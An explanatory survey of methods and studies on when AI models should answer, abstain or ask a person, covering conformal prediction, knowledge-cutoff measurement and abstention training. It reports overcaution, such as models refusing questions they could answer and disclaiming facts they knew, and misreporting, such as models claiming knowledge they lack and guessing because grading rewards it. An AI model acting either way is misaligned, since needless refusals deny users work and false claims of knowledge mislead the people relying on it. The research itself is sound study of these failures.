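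The theory assumes that the same expert, with the same policy, produced the recordings in both environments. Goel, Pei and Wang relax this to allow different experts, provided that a single policy comes close to both. The bound weakens with the square root of the mismatch. If the best single policy departs from each expert on up to 4% of journeys, the corresponding part of the bound is 20%, before constants. No version of the guarantee is useful when an expert has changed aims altogether, as Alice did when the pandemic began. The limit on how often the agent stops in the new environment also loosens as the shift grows, so after a large change the agent may hand over almost every time.

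### Conformal prediction and the robot KnowNo

The methods described so far look for unfamiliar inputs or disagreement between models. Conformal prediction instead uses a model's past performance to decide how many answers to keep under consideration. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. The system, KnowNo, asks a person when more than one next step remains plausible.

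In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the researchers collect example scenarios and label the correct option in each. The score for each scenario is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. Suppose there are 400 scenarios and the robot should succeed 90% of the time. The method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 361, which is 401 × 0.90 rounded up. If that score is 0.80, then in a new scenario the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

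If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, or none, it asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which to use. If they get 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts.

The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose the 400 old scenarios and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 401 is equally likely. The new scenario's score is equally likely to take any position, so it has a 361/401 chance, or just over 90%, of falling in the first 361. Whenever it does, the correct option is in the set. The robot then either carries out that option or offers it to a person, who is assumed to choose correctly. Ren and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. They also adjust the calculation so that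 one calibration set can serve many new scenarios, with 99% confidence that the set is a good one.

Unlike the cost rule, this guarantee does not require calibrated confidence. A poorly calibrated model still succeeds at the chosen rate, but it keeps more options and asks more questions. In experiments, Ren and colleagues' method needed 10% to 24% less help than other methods. For tasks with several steps, where one action affects the next situation, they treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by the step on which the model was least confident in the correct option.

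The 90% guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so the robot could fail on every instance of a rare kind of task and still meet it. A change in conditions removes even the average guarantee, because the old and new scenarios are no longer exchangeable. Suppose a household replaces its microwave-safe plastic bowls with ones that melt, and the robot's description of the scene does not show the difference. The model still gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.85, so the bowl remains the only option in the set and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

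Adaptive versions of conformal prediction recover part of the guarantee by using feedback. In the best-known one, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, the system adjusts its working error rate after each case. Let ε be the target rate of misses, where a miss is a case in which the set left out the right answer. Let ε_t be the rate used for case t, and let m_t be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

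ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ(ε − m_t),

where γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the working rate, so the next set is larger and the system is more likely to ask. A success raises it slightly. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average rate of misses = ε + (ε_1 − ε_(T+1))/(γT).

The working rate cannot go far below 0 or above 1. Once it reaches 0, the set includes every option and no miss can occur, so the rate rises again. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, however conditions change. With a target of 10%, a starting rate of 10% and γ at 0.05, there can be at most 103 misses in 1,000 cases.

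This calculation doesn't require exchangeability, so it also covers concept shift. But it limits only the long-run average. At these settings, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, so after three misses in a row the system includes every option and asks about everything. If there are no more misses, it starts to narrow its sets again about eight cases later. It may then repeat the same mistake unless someone has updated the old scores with new cases. The system also has to find out after every case whether it missed, including the cases it handled alone. In a kitchen, a melted bowl reveals the miss, but an employer given the wrong lead limit may not discover the error for years.

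The table lists what each method guarantees, what has to stay the same, and which changes it can handle.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ learning | Few wrong answers on new inputs and little abstention on training-like ones | Same labelling rule; unlabelled examples of the new inputs | Covariate shift |
| Abstention at a price (Kalai and Kanade) | Low average cost of errors and abstentions on new inputs | Same labelling rule; unlabelled examples of the new inputs | Covariate shift |
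| Sequential abstention (Yu and Blanchard) | Small shares of wrong answers and needless abstentions over time | Same labelling rule; feedback on past cases | Unfamiliar inputs inserted among ordinary ones |
| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues) | Risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's while questions become rarer | Fixed, learnable mentor policy; reliable measure of similarity | Unfamiliar inputs |
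| Selective imitation (Goel and colleagues) | Near-expert performance until the agent stops, with few stops in the training environment | Same or similar expert policy; unlabelled recordings from the new environment | Changed dynamics |
| KnowNo (Ren and colleagues) | Chosen success rate, averaged over scenarios | Old and new scenarios from the same distribution; accurate human help | None after calibration |
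| Adaptive conformal prediction | Chosen rate of misses in the long run | Feedback after every case | Any, including concept shift, but only on average and after some misses |

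## Do models know where their knowledge ends?

A model can infer from today's date that the world may have changed, but only if it has some sense of where its knowledge ends. Besides the stated and effective cutoffs, a model has a self-reported cutoff, the date it gives when a user asks. For some models, these three dates are years apart.

A model that gives the wrong date may still identify questions it can't answer. Researchers therefore compare, for each time period, the questions a model answers correctly with those to which it responds "I don't know".

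### Why the effective cutoff can be years early

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined the effective cutoff and showed how to estimate it without access to the training data. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text that resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity, especially if the training data repeated it many times.

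The researchers took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the opening of each version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the most extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three older models, Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The developers had deliberately included that copy three times. The RedPajama models' training data contained a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

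Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the reason. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 contains many pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the RedPajama data was from versions older than 2023. The software that developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Another model's developers, those of FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their data still contained Wikipedia articles from other sites.

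A model's answers can therefore miss a change that happened before its stated cutoff. If a legal limit changed a few months before the training data end, the data may contain a handful of documents with the new limit and thousands with the old one. Comparing the date of the change with the stated cutoff would then wrongly suggest that the model's answers are up to date.

Perplexity is an indirect measure, because a model can predict an old article well and still answer a question with newer information. Perplexity also often stays near its lowest over a wide range of dates, so it identifies a period better than a month. The method also requires token probabilities, which are not available for many commercial models.

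### Refusing questions about the news

Pęzik and colleagues needed only the models' answers. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week of news, whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted. They kept "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" and rejected questions such as one asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

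Each model was told not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it agreed with the correct one. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for one and 0.83 for the other (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

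To find where a model's knowledge ended, the researchers put its scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm called PELT. It divides the series into segments so as to minimise

misfit within the segments + penalty × number of divisions.

The misfit is small when the scores in each segment are close to their average. The penalty stops the algorithm from giving every question its own segment, because a division is kept only when the average shifts enough to outweigh the penalty. The algorithm can find several changepoints, which suits models whose knowledge becomes sparser before it ends.

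The table gives the results for four models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, xAI's Grok 4, and Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is the smallest of the four.

| Model | Measured changepoints | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Refusals before the first changepoint | Refusals after the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | August 2024 | November 2023 | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | July 2024 | September 2021 | 5.9% | 32.2% |
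| Grok 4 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023, December 2024 | January 2025 | April 2024 | 28.7% | 95.1% |

All four models refused more often on questions about events after their knowledge ended, but by very different amounts. GPT-OSS-120B still attempted about two-thirds of the questions it had no data on. Its average score there was 0.19 out of 2, so most of those attempts were wrong. Gemma 3 4B attempted seven in eight. It also did badly on events from before its changepoint, averaging 0.36, and refused almost none of those questions. Its problem is broader than outdated training, since it rarely declines questions it can't answer, whatever the reason.

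Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly everything it should have, but it also refused 47% of questions about events between its two changepoints, when it still had some knowledge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions concern events after a model's data end. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 4 would refuse 95 of the 100 and about 420 of the other 900, while Grok 4 would refuse 77 and about 60. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small Alibaba model, is close to the model that always asks, as it refused 87% of all questions. Its scores were so uniformly low that the algorithm found no changepoint.

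Many of Claude Sonnet 4's earlier refusals may have been sensible. Assuming refusals scored zero, it averaged about 1.75 out of 2 on the questions it answered, both before February 2023 and between the changepoints. It kept up the quality of its answers by answering fewer questions as its knowledge became sparser. A selective predictor should behave this way, but we can't tell from these data how many of the refused questions it would have got right.

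The instruction to write "I don't know" probably raised all the refusal rates. Llama 3.1 had no such instruction when it answered the blood lead question without a caveat.

### Asking a model for its cutoff

Models are poor sources on their own cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured knowledge ended and almost three years before the date OpenAI states. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, when its stated cutoff was August 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that training may have made GPT-OSS-120B very conservative about what it claims to know, or that it assesses itself badly. Models may also learn such dates from text about earlier models. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

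Models also don't behave as their self-reported cutoffs would suggest. Grok 4 placed its cutoff in late 2023, yet it answered questions about most of 2024 accurately and seldom refused them. A system that compared today's date with Grok 4's estimate would ask a person about a year's worth of events that the model already knew well. GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff was too late, since its scores had already collapsed on questions about events ten months before that date.

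Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to mark a precise boundary. The cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, while examples of human preferences collected later add some newer information. Only the release date is a firm upper limit, though a developer can still add later facts to the instructions that precede each conversation.

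A model's account of what it knows can also depend on the prompt. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, replied that it had no record of a meeting. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The researchers can't confirm that it already knew the date, because press reports in October had discussed a November visit and the model may have guessed the day.

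### Right answers that a model disclaims

When a model refuses to answer, researchers can't see what it would have answered. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by making models choose an answer even when they said they didn't know. They were interested in financial forecasting, where analysts often test a model on past events. The test is worthless if the model already knows what happened, and analysts may rely on the model to tell them whether it does.

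The benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For each numerical fact, the model chose from four values. A separate question listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The models had no search or other tools.

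Someone who has never seen a figure can often get it right by repeating last month's, so the researchers measured knowledge only on the numerical facts where this fails. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight in scoring its decisions. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

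They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above

chance + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − chance).

A model that was right on 81% of facts from 2015 to 2020 would reach its boundary when its accuracy fell to 54%. The end of a model's claims is the last quarter for which it claimed knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015–2020.

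For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, both boundaries fell in the third quarter of 2024. Its stated cutoff is September 2024, and the model gave October 2024 when reporting its own. By these measures, GPT-5 can identify where its knowledge ends. It disclaimed knowledge of all 231 controlled facts from after the boundary.

GPT-5 also disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the 1,109 facts from before the boundary, or about 510. When it had to choose a value for these facts, it was right 75% of the time. For example, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51. Only 231 of its roughly 741 disclaimers, or 31%, concerned facts past the boundary. If each disclaimer led to a request for human input, most requests would be about the period its training covers.

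Luck explains part of that 75%. If GPT-5 knew a share k of the disclaimed facts and guessed the rest at the chance rate, then

0.75 = k + (1 − k) × 0.27,

which makes k about 0.66. On this estimate it knew some 335 of the 510 facts it disclaimed.

Whether these disclaimers are too cautious depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a question. If GPT-5 acted on its best guess when it said it did not know a fact, it would be wrong a quarter of the time. With a question at $20 and a mistake at $200, guessing would cost $50 on average, so asking is better. Guessing becomes the better choice only when a mistake costs less than $80. When GPT-5 said it knew a fact, it was right 95% of the time, so acting on its answer would cost $10 on average, less than asking. Its statements about what it knew were therefore useful for deciding when to ask, even though "I do not know" was often untrue.

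The table shows how the four main models' disclaimers divided at their boundaries.

| Model | Facts past the boundary | Disclaimed before the boundary | Right on those | Disclaimed after the boundary | Share of disclaimers that concerned facts past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17% | 46% | 75% | 100% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 57% | 53% | 96% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 60% | 37% | 97% | 42% |
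| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 22% | 31% | 78% | 76% |

The last column depends heavily on the second, because a model with an earlier boundary has more facts beyond it. The two disclaimer rates make it easier to judge how informative a disclaimer is. GPT-5 was about 2.2 times as likely to disclaim a fact from after its boundary as one from before it, and GPT-4o about 1.6 times. If only 1% of questions were about the period after the boundary, about 2% of GPT-5's disclaimers would be on those questions.

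### Claims that outlast the knowledge

Llama 3.3, a 2024 model from Meta, made the opposite mistake. Its knowledge of the financial facts ended in the second quarter of 2021, after which its accuracy was close to chance. It kept claiming to know such facts until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Across all the quarters after its knowledge ended, it claimed to know 22% of the controlled facts, or about 140.

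The length of this gap doesn't depend much on the threshold the researchers chose. With a lower threshold it was still six or seven quarters, though GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six.

Meta states that Llama 3.3's cutoff is December 2023, and the model gives the same date. On news questions, Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge ended in September 2023 and that it refused 96% of questions about later events. Its effective cutoff for monthly financial figures is more than two years earlier than for news. One likely reason is that a major news story appears in many more documents than a month's exchange rate, though neither team tested this. A model can learn to refuse questions about events after a single date, but that won't help with subjects on which its knowledge ended long before.

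Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts, but their accuracy on the controlled ones was 36% to 37%, not far above chance.

A model's claims about what it knew also varied with the kind of fact. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of share prices but got 59% right. For interest-rate decisions, all four main models' claims were fairly close to their accuracy. When asked for precise numbers, models seem to give a disclaimer whether or not they can answer correctly.

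The wording of the prompt also affected how often models claimed prior knowledge. Qian and colleagues asked the models to predict a value, then repeated the request, telling them to assume the date was the end of the previous month. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%, also with almost no change in accuracy. An escalation rule that relies on a model's statements about its knowledge could therefore behave quite differently after someone edits the prompt.

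These results cover one country and one kind of material, and each model answered each prompt once. The controls only partly rule out models extrapolating from trends, so some of the correct answers that GPT-5 disclaimed may have been good forecasts. This hardly matters for deciding when to ask, because a request is needless whether the model would have remembered the right answer or inferred it.

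### Dates or unfamiliar names

A model that refuses a question about a recent event may be responding to the date or only to unfamiliar people and things in the question. In the second case, it could miss silent changes, where every name is familiar.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) put 3,000 questions to models in August 2026. A quarter of the questions concerned events after the models' cutoffs, a quarter concerned people, places and works that the researchers had invented, and a quarter concerned obscure but real facts. The rest came with a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. The 14 models analysed ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku to the newer Claude 5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4-mini. None had search tools or could reason at length before answering.

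The models declined or hedged on between 28% (GPT-4o mini) and 86% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) of all questions. Only 4.8% of responses to the post-cutoff questions were correct and unhedged, so luck and leaked knowledge had little effect there.

Şenol and colleagues combined restraint, avoidance of false statements and calibration into one score, and computed it for each kind of question. Across the 14 models, scores on post-cutoff events and on invented entities had a correlation of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. A model that avoided making up details about an invented institute usually also avoided making up events after its cutoff. One would expect this if models react mainly to unfamiliar names and the date contributes little.

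Other explanations fit as well. The four Claude models took the top four places overall, with scores of 0.78 or more, and the next model scored 0.59. Two groups this far apart can produce a high correlation even if the scores within each group are only loosely related. Anthropic may have trained its models to be more cautious about everything. The correlation was also calculated across models, so it doesn't show why any one model refused a particular question. The researchers included no matching questions about events before the cutoff, so they can't tell whether a model recognized the boundary or tends to refuse questions in general.

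The financial questions give better evidence that dates matter, because a question like "What was U.S. headline CPI inflation in June 2023?" uses the same familiar words whatever the month. GPT-5 disclaimed all such facts from after its boundary and fewer than half of those from before it, so it must have responded at least partly to the date.

Şenol and colleagues also warn about their automatic grader, which used fixed rules to sort responses into refusals, hedged answers, and confident answers that were right or wrong. Two people independently sorted 560 responses and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, but the grader's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41, rising to 0.67 when the task was just to separate restraint from a definite answer. On average the grader understated restraint by 14 percentage points, though by less for Claude models than for the others. The four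 Claude models still came first with human labels, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

The researchers also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer, and told the model to report 0 if it had given no factual answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of refusals came with the required 0. Claude 5 Sonnet often reported numbers like 95 to 98 when it refused, apparently meaning it was confident in refusing. A system that asks for human input only when a model's stated confidence is below 90% would proceed after these refusals without asking.

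### Questions that take something for granted

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) looked more closely at how models treat things that don't exist. They built about 62,000 plausible terms and names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Any information a model gives about such a term is invented, so they counted every response that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

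They varied whether the question took the thing's existence for granted. Six widely used open models hallucinated 16% of the time when asked whether a term existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was much larger for GPT-OSS-20B on its lowest reasoning setting. It wrongly accepted 4% of the invented terms when asked directly if they existed, but supplied a meaning for 55% and a place for 73%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did no better on the direct question for invented names of events, places and creative works.

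A model can therefore have the information it needs to doubt a question and still not use it. The same may happen with outdated facts. The question "What is the lead limit for factory workers?" assumes that the model's figure is still in force, just as a question about the meaning of "hemophilia lymphoma" assumes that the disease exists. A model that answers the lead question without expressing doubt might express it when asked separately whether the limit could have changed, but Jung and Gonen did not test such questions.

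Models treated rare real things much like invented ones. Across eight models and several kinds of question, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare concepts, compared with 0.32 for common concepts. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. If familiarity drives abstention, a model will tend to ask needlessly about rare things that haven't changed and fail to ask about common things that have.

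Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations generally became rarer as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then became more common again at 32 billion. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 responses in which a model declined to answer and found that 11 included false statements about related subjects.

### From "I don't know" to asking a person

These benchmarks all test factual knowledge, mostly without tools, but many deployed models can search. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often correctly declined to answer questions about invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing. A search for a legal limit that has changed may find many pages, most of them old. Models also may not accept what a search finds, and some chatbots have denied real news from after their training.

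None of the tests isolates silent changes. Most of the news questions describe a particular event, and every financial question names a month, so the model can compare the event or month with its training cutoff. The tests also don't cover changed aims. With these gaps, a model could score perfectly on all of them and still book a restaurant for Alice during a pandemic.

The models could not ask a person for help in any of these experiments. Answering "I don't know" took up nobody's time and ended the exchange. A model that often gives that answer under those conditions might not stop halfway through a task to consult someone, especially if its training rewarded finishing. If each request took up a colleague's time, GPT-5 might ask about far fewer share prices than it said it didn't know.

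Refusal rates seem to depend on training as well as knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues compared a model from the French company Mistral with a version that other developers had trained further. The original refused nearly all questions about events in 2025 and answered the other 15 wrongly. The retrained version earned at least partial marks on 47 of 252 questions from after its cutoff, so it attempted at least that many, but its average score on those questions was still very low. The extra training made it more likely to answer questions about events it mostly had no knowledge of.

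## Experiments that train models to say they do not know

Training affects how readily a model declines to answer, so researchers have tried to train models to decline questions they would get wrong. Most of these experiments concern ordinary gaps in knowledge or skill, such as a maths problem that is too hard. The results apply to outdated training only if a model that learns to decline in those cases also does so when the world has changed since its training.

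### Labels from a model's own mistakes

Early methods used fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions and answers. Two from 2024 are R-Tuning and Idk-SFT, the latter by Qinyuan Cheng and others. The trainers ask the model questions whose answers they already know. They pair each question with the correct answer if the model got it right, or with "I don't know" if it didn't. They then fine-tune the model on these pairs, so its own mistakes determine which questions it learns to decline.

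Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that these labels are costly to collect and apply only to the model version that the trainers tested. If a newer version has learned an answer, the old label trains it to say that it does not know.

A change in the world does more harm. If trainers had asked a model in 2023 for the European limit on lead in workers' blood, it would have answered 70, which matched their answer key. They would then have added the question to the training set as one the model should answer. After the limit changed, this fine-tuning would have made the model more likely to give the outdated figure.

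A small share of the fine-tuning examples can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which examples most affected abstention in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. When they rewrote the answers in 2.5% of the examples as statements of uncertainty, the models abstained on more unanswerable questions. When they made the answers confident instead, the models abstained on fewer. A developer who fine-tunes a model for some other purpose could therefore unintentionally change how often it abstains.

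R-Tuning can also make a model decline too much. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B and tested the model on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The R-Tuned model answered 49% of the questions and got 43% of all the questions right. The original model got 57% right when it answered only the 74% of questions on which its confidence passed a threshold. R-Tuning therefore lost at least 14 correct answers per 100 questions. The R-Tuned model also did not choose well which questions to decline. After raising the threshold so that the original model answered as many questions as the R-Tuned one, 8.5% of the original model's answers were wrong, compared with 12.2% of the R-Tuned model's.

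### Why guessing pays

In 2025, Adam Kalai and three co-authors argued that models guess because developers grade them in a way that rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then scores higher on average than "I don't know", even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Many benchmarks grade this way, and so does much of the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve models at maths and programming.

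Telling a model that wrong answers lose points may not fix this. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried it with 11 leading models on school maths, medical and graduate-level science questions. They told each model that it could abstain, that a wrong answer would lose it 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and that it should maximise its expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, whereas always abstaining would score zero.

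Models trained for long reasoning, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better, and some became less accurate when the penalty rose. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Putting the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore changed the training reward instead of the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

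p − λ(1 − p).

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 50% if λ is 1, or above 91% if λ is 10. This is equivalent to the cost rule, with λ equal to c_w/c_l − 1. If asking costs $20 (c_l) and a mistake costs $200 (c_w), λ is 9 and the threshold is 90%.

The researchers first tested the method on logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants. With λ at 0, meaning no penalty, the model almost never declined to answer. With λ at 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers from about 15% of puzzles to fewer than 2%, but also reduced correct answers from about 84% to 77.5%.

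Heavier penalties made training less stable. With λ at 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles during one phase of training, but later declined only 10% of them. With λ at 20, it learned to decline every puzzle.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The table shows its results on 2,538 problems. The last column gives the cost at the prices used earlier, $20 for each declined problem and $200 for each mistake, assuming that the person who takes over a declined problem solves it.

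| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | $22.80 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | $13.70 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | $12.40 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lost only 1 correct answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 removed three-quarters of the errors but lost 26 correct answers per 100. At these prices, the higher penalty was still slightly cheaper because asking costs much less than a mistake. If asking cost $40 each time, the model trained with a penalty of 10 would cost about $19 per problem, and the one trained with a penalty of 1 about $15. The best penalty therefore depends on the cost of asking, which the trainers may not know.

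Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for a single penalty.

The model sometimes declined puzzles it could solve. When the researchers let the λ = 1 model retry the puzzles it had declined, the share it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Retrying works here because each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but it can't help a model find a legal limit that changed after its training.

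### Models that learn to decline everything

The logic-puzzle model that declined everything is an example of a common problem, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it arises. The paper considers fallbacks more generally, such as undoing changes to a database or handing a task to another model. A success earns 1, a fallback earns c and an error earns 0. The model should therefore try only when its chance of success is above c, so a c of 0.8 corresponds to a λ of 4.

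Suppose c is 0.4 and an untrained model succeeds on 20% of its attempts. Trying earns 0.2 on average and falling back earns 0.4, so training makes fallbacks more likely until the model falls back nearly every time. All its attempts at a question then earn the same reward, so none is above average and training has nothing to reinforce. The model stops improving, even though it could have succeeded more often with practice.

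Arora and colleagues saw this in a maze where an agent could either look for the goal or go to a safe square nearby. The agent stopped using the safe square when c was 0.1 and always went there when c was 0.3 or more. The researchers also tried tying the fallback reward to the model's current success rate. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on maths problems at first declined to answer about 30% of them, but almost none later in training.

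Their solution, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

With a logarithm, doubling the chance of success adds the same amount whether the chance rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so the incentive to succeed remains strong even when the model almost always falls back.

They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with five instructions, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", each with its own value of c. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, but the success rate also fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems to begin with, it lost at least about 15% of its correct answers.

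The cautious model was also less selective than its reward justified. With c at 0.8, an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The model answered at most 27% of the problems, and at most two-thirds of those answers were right. The logarithm may be part of the reason. It falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the model must sometimes try. For a problem that the model solves on 10% of its attempts, the formula is highest when it tries about 22% of the time, whereas the ordinary reward is highest when it never tries. The practical version of the formula reduces this effect with a smoothing constant.

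In a test with the game Minesweeper, training for caution increased the win rate. The model had 12 turns to uncover every safe square on a small board with six mines. Uncovering a mine counted as an error, and running out of turns counted as a fallback. After ordinary training, the model won 67.4% of games and made an error in 17.0%. With c at 0.5, it won 77.4% and made an error in 6.0%. The model with ordinary training made most of its errors late in the game, when it was unlikely to finish in time and a safe move earned nothing. An agent that has fallen behind on a real task could have the same incentive to gamble. But in Minesweeper the model could always pass a turn safely by choosing a square it had already uncovered, and few real tasks have such a safe option.

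### Better answers or better abstention

A model can make fewer errors after abstention training for two reasons. It may have become better at choosing which questions to decline, or it may simply give better answers. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by counting errors:

errors left = errors at the start − net errors corrected − errors withheld.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines to answer 30 of the 100, including 24 that it had got wrong. Among the 70 it still answers, it corrects 3 more wrong answers than it introduces, which leaves 13 errors.

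A comparison of two methods is fair only if both answer the same share of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second model might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

Zhang and colleagues applied this test to TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, about 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. They then had the original models answer each question several times, and withheld the answers whose meaning varied most. This check was right about 85% of the time. TruthRL's remaining advantage was answering more questions correctly.

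The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a separate confidence score to decide when a model should abstain. Their best version used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this version's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, so its advantage over that method is modest.

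They also found that changing the reward did not reliably change how often a model answered. In TruthRL, giving a model 0.5 points for abstaining should make it answer only when its confidence is above 75%, and deducting 0.5 points should lower this threshold to 25%. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of questions when abstaining earned points and 73.9% when it lost them. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. Mohamadi and colleagues found much larger changes with their penalties. The λ rule therefore describes what a model should do under a given reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

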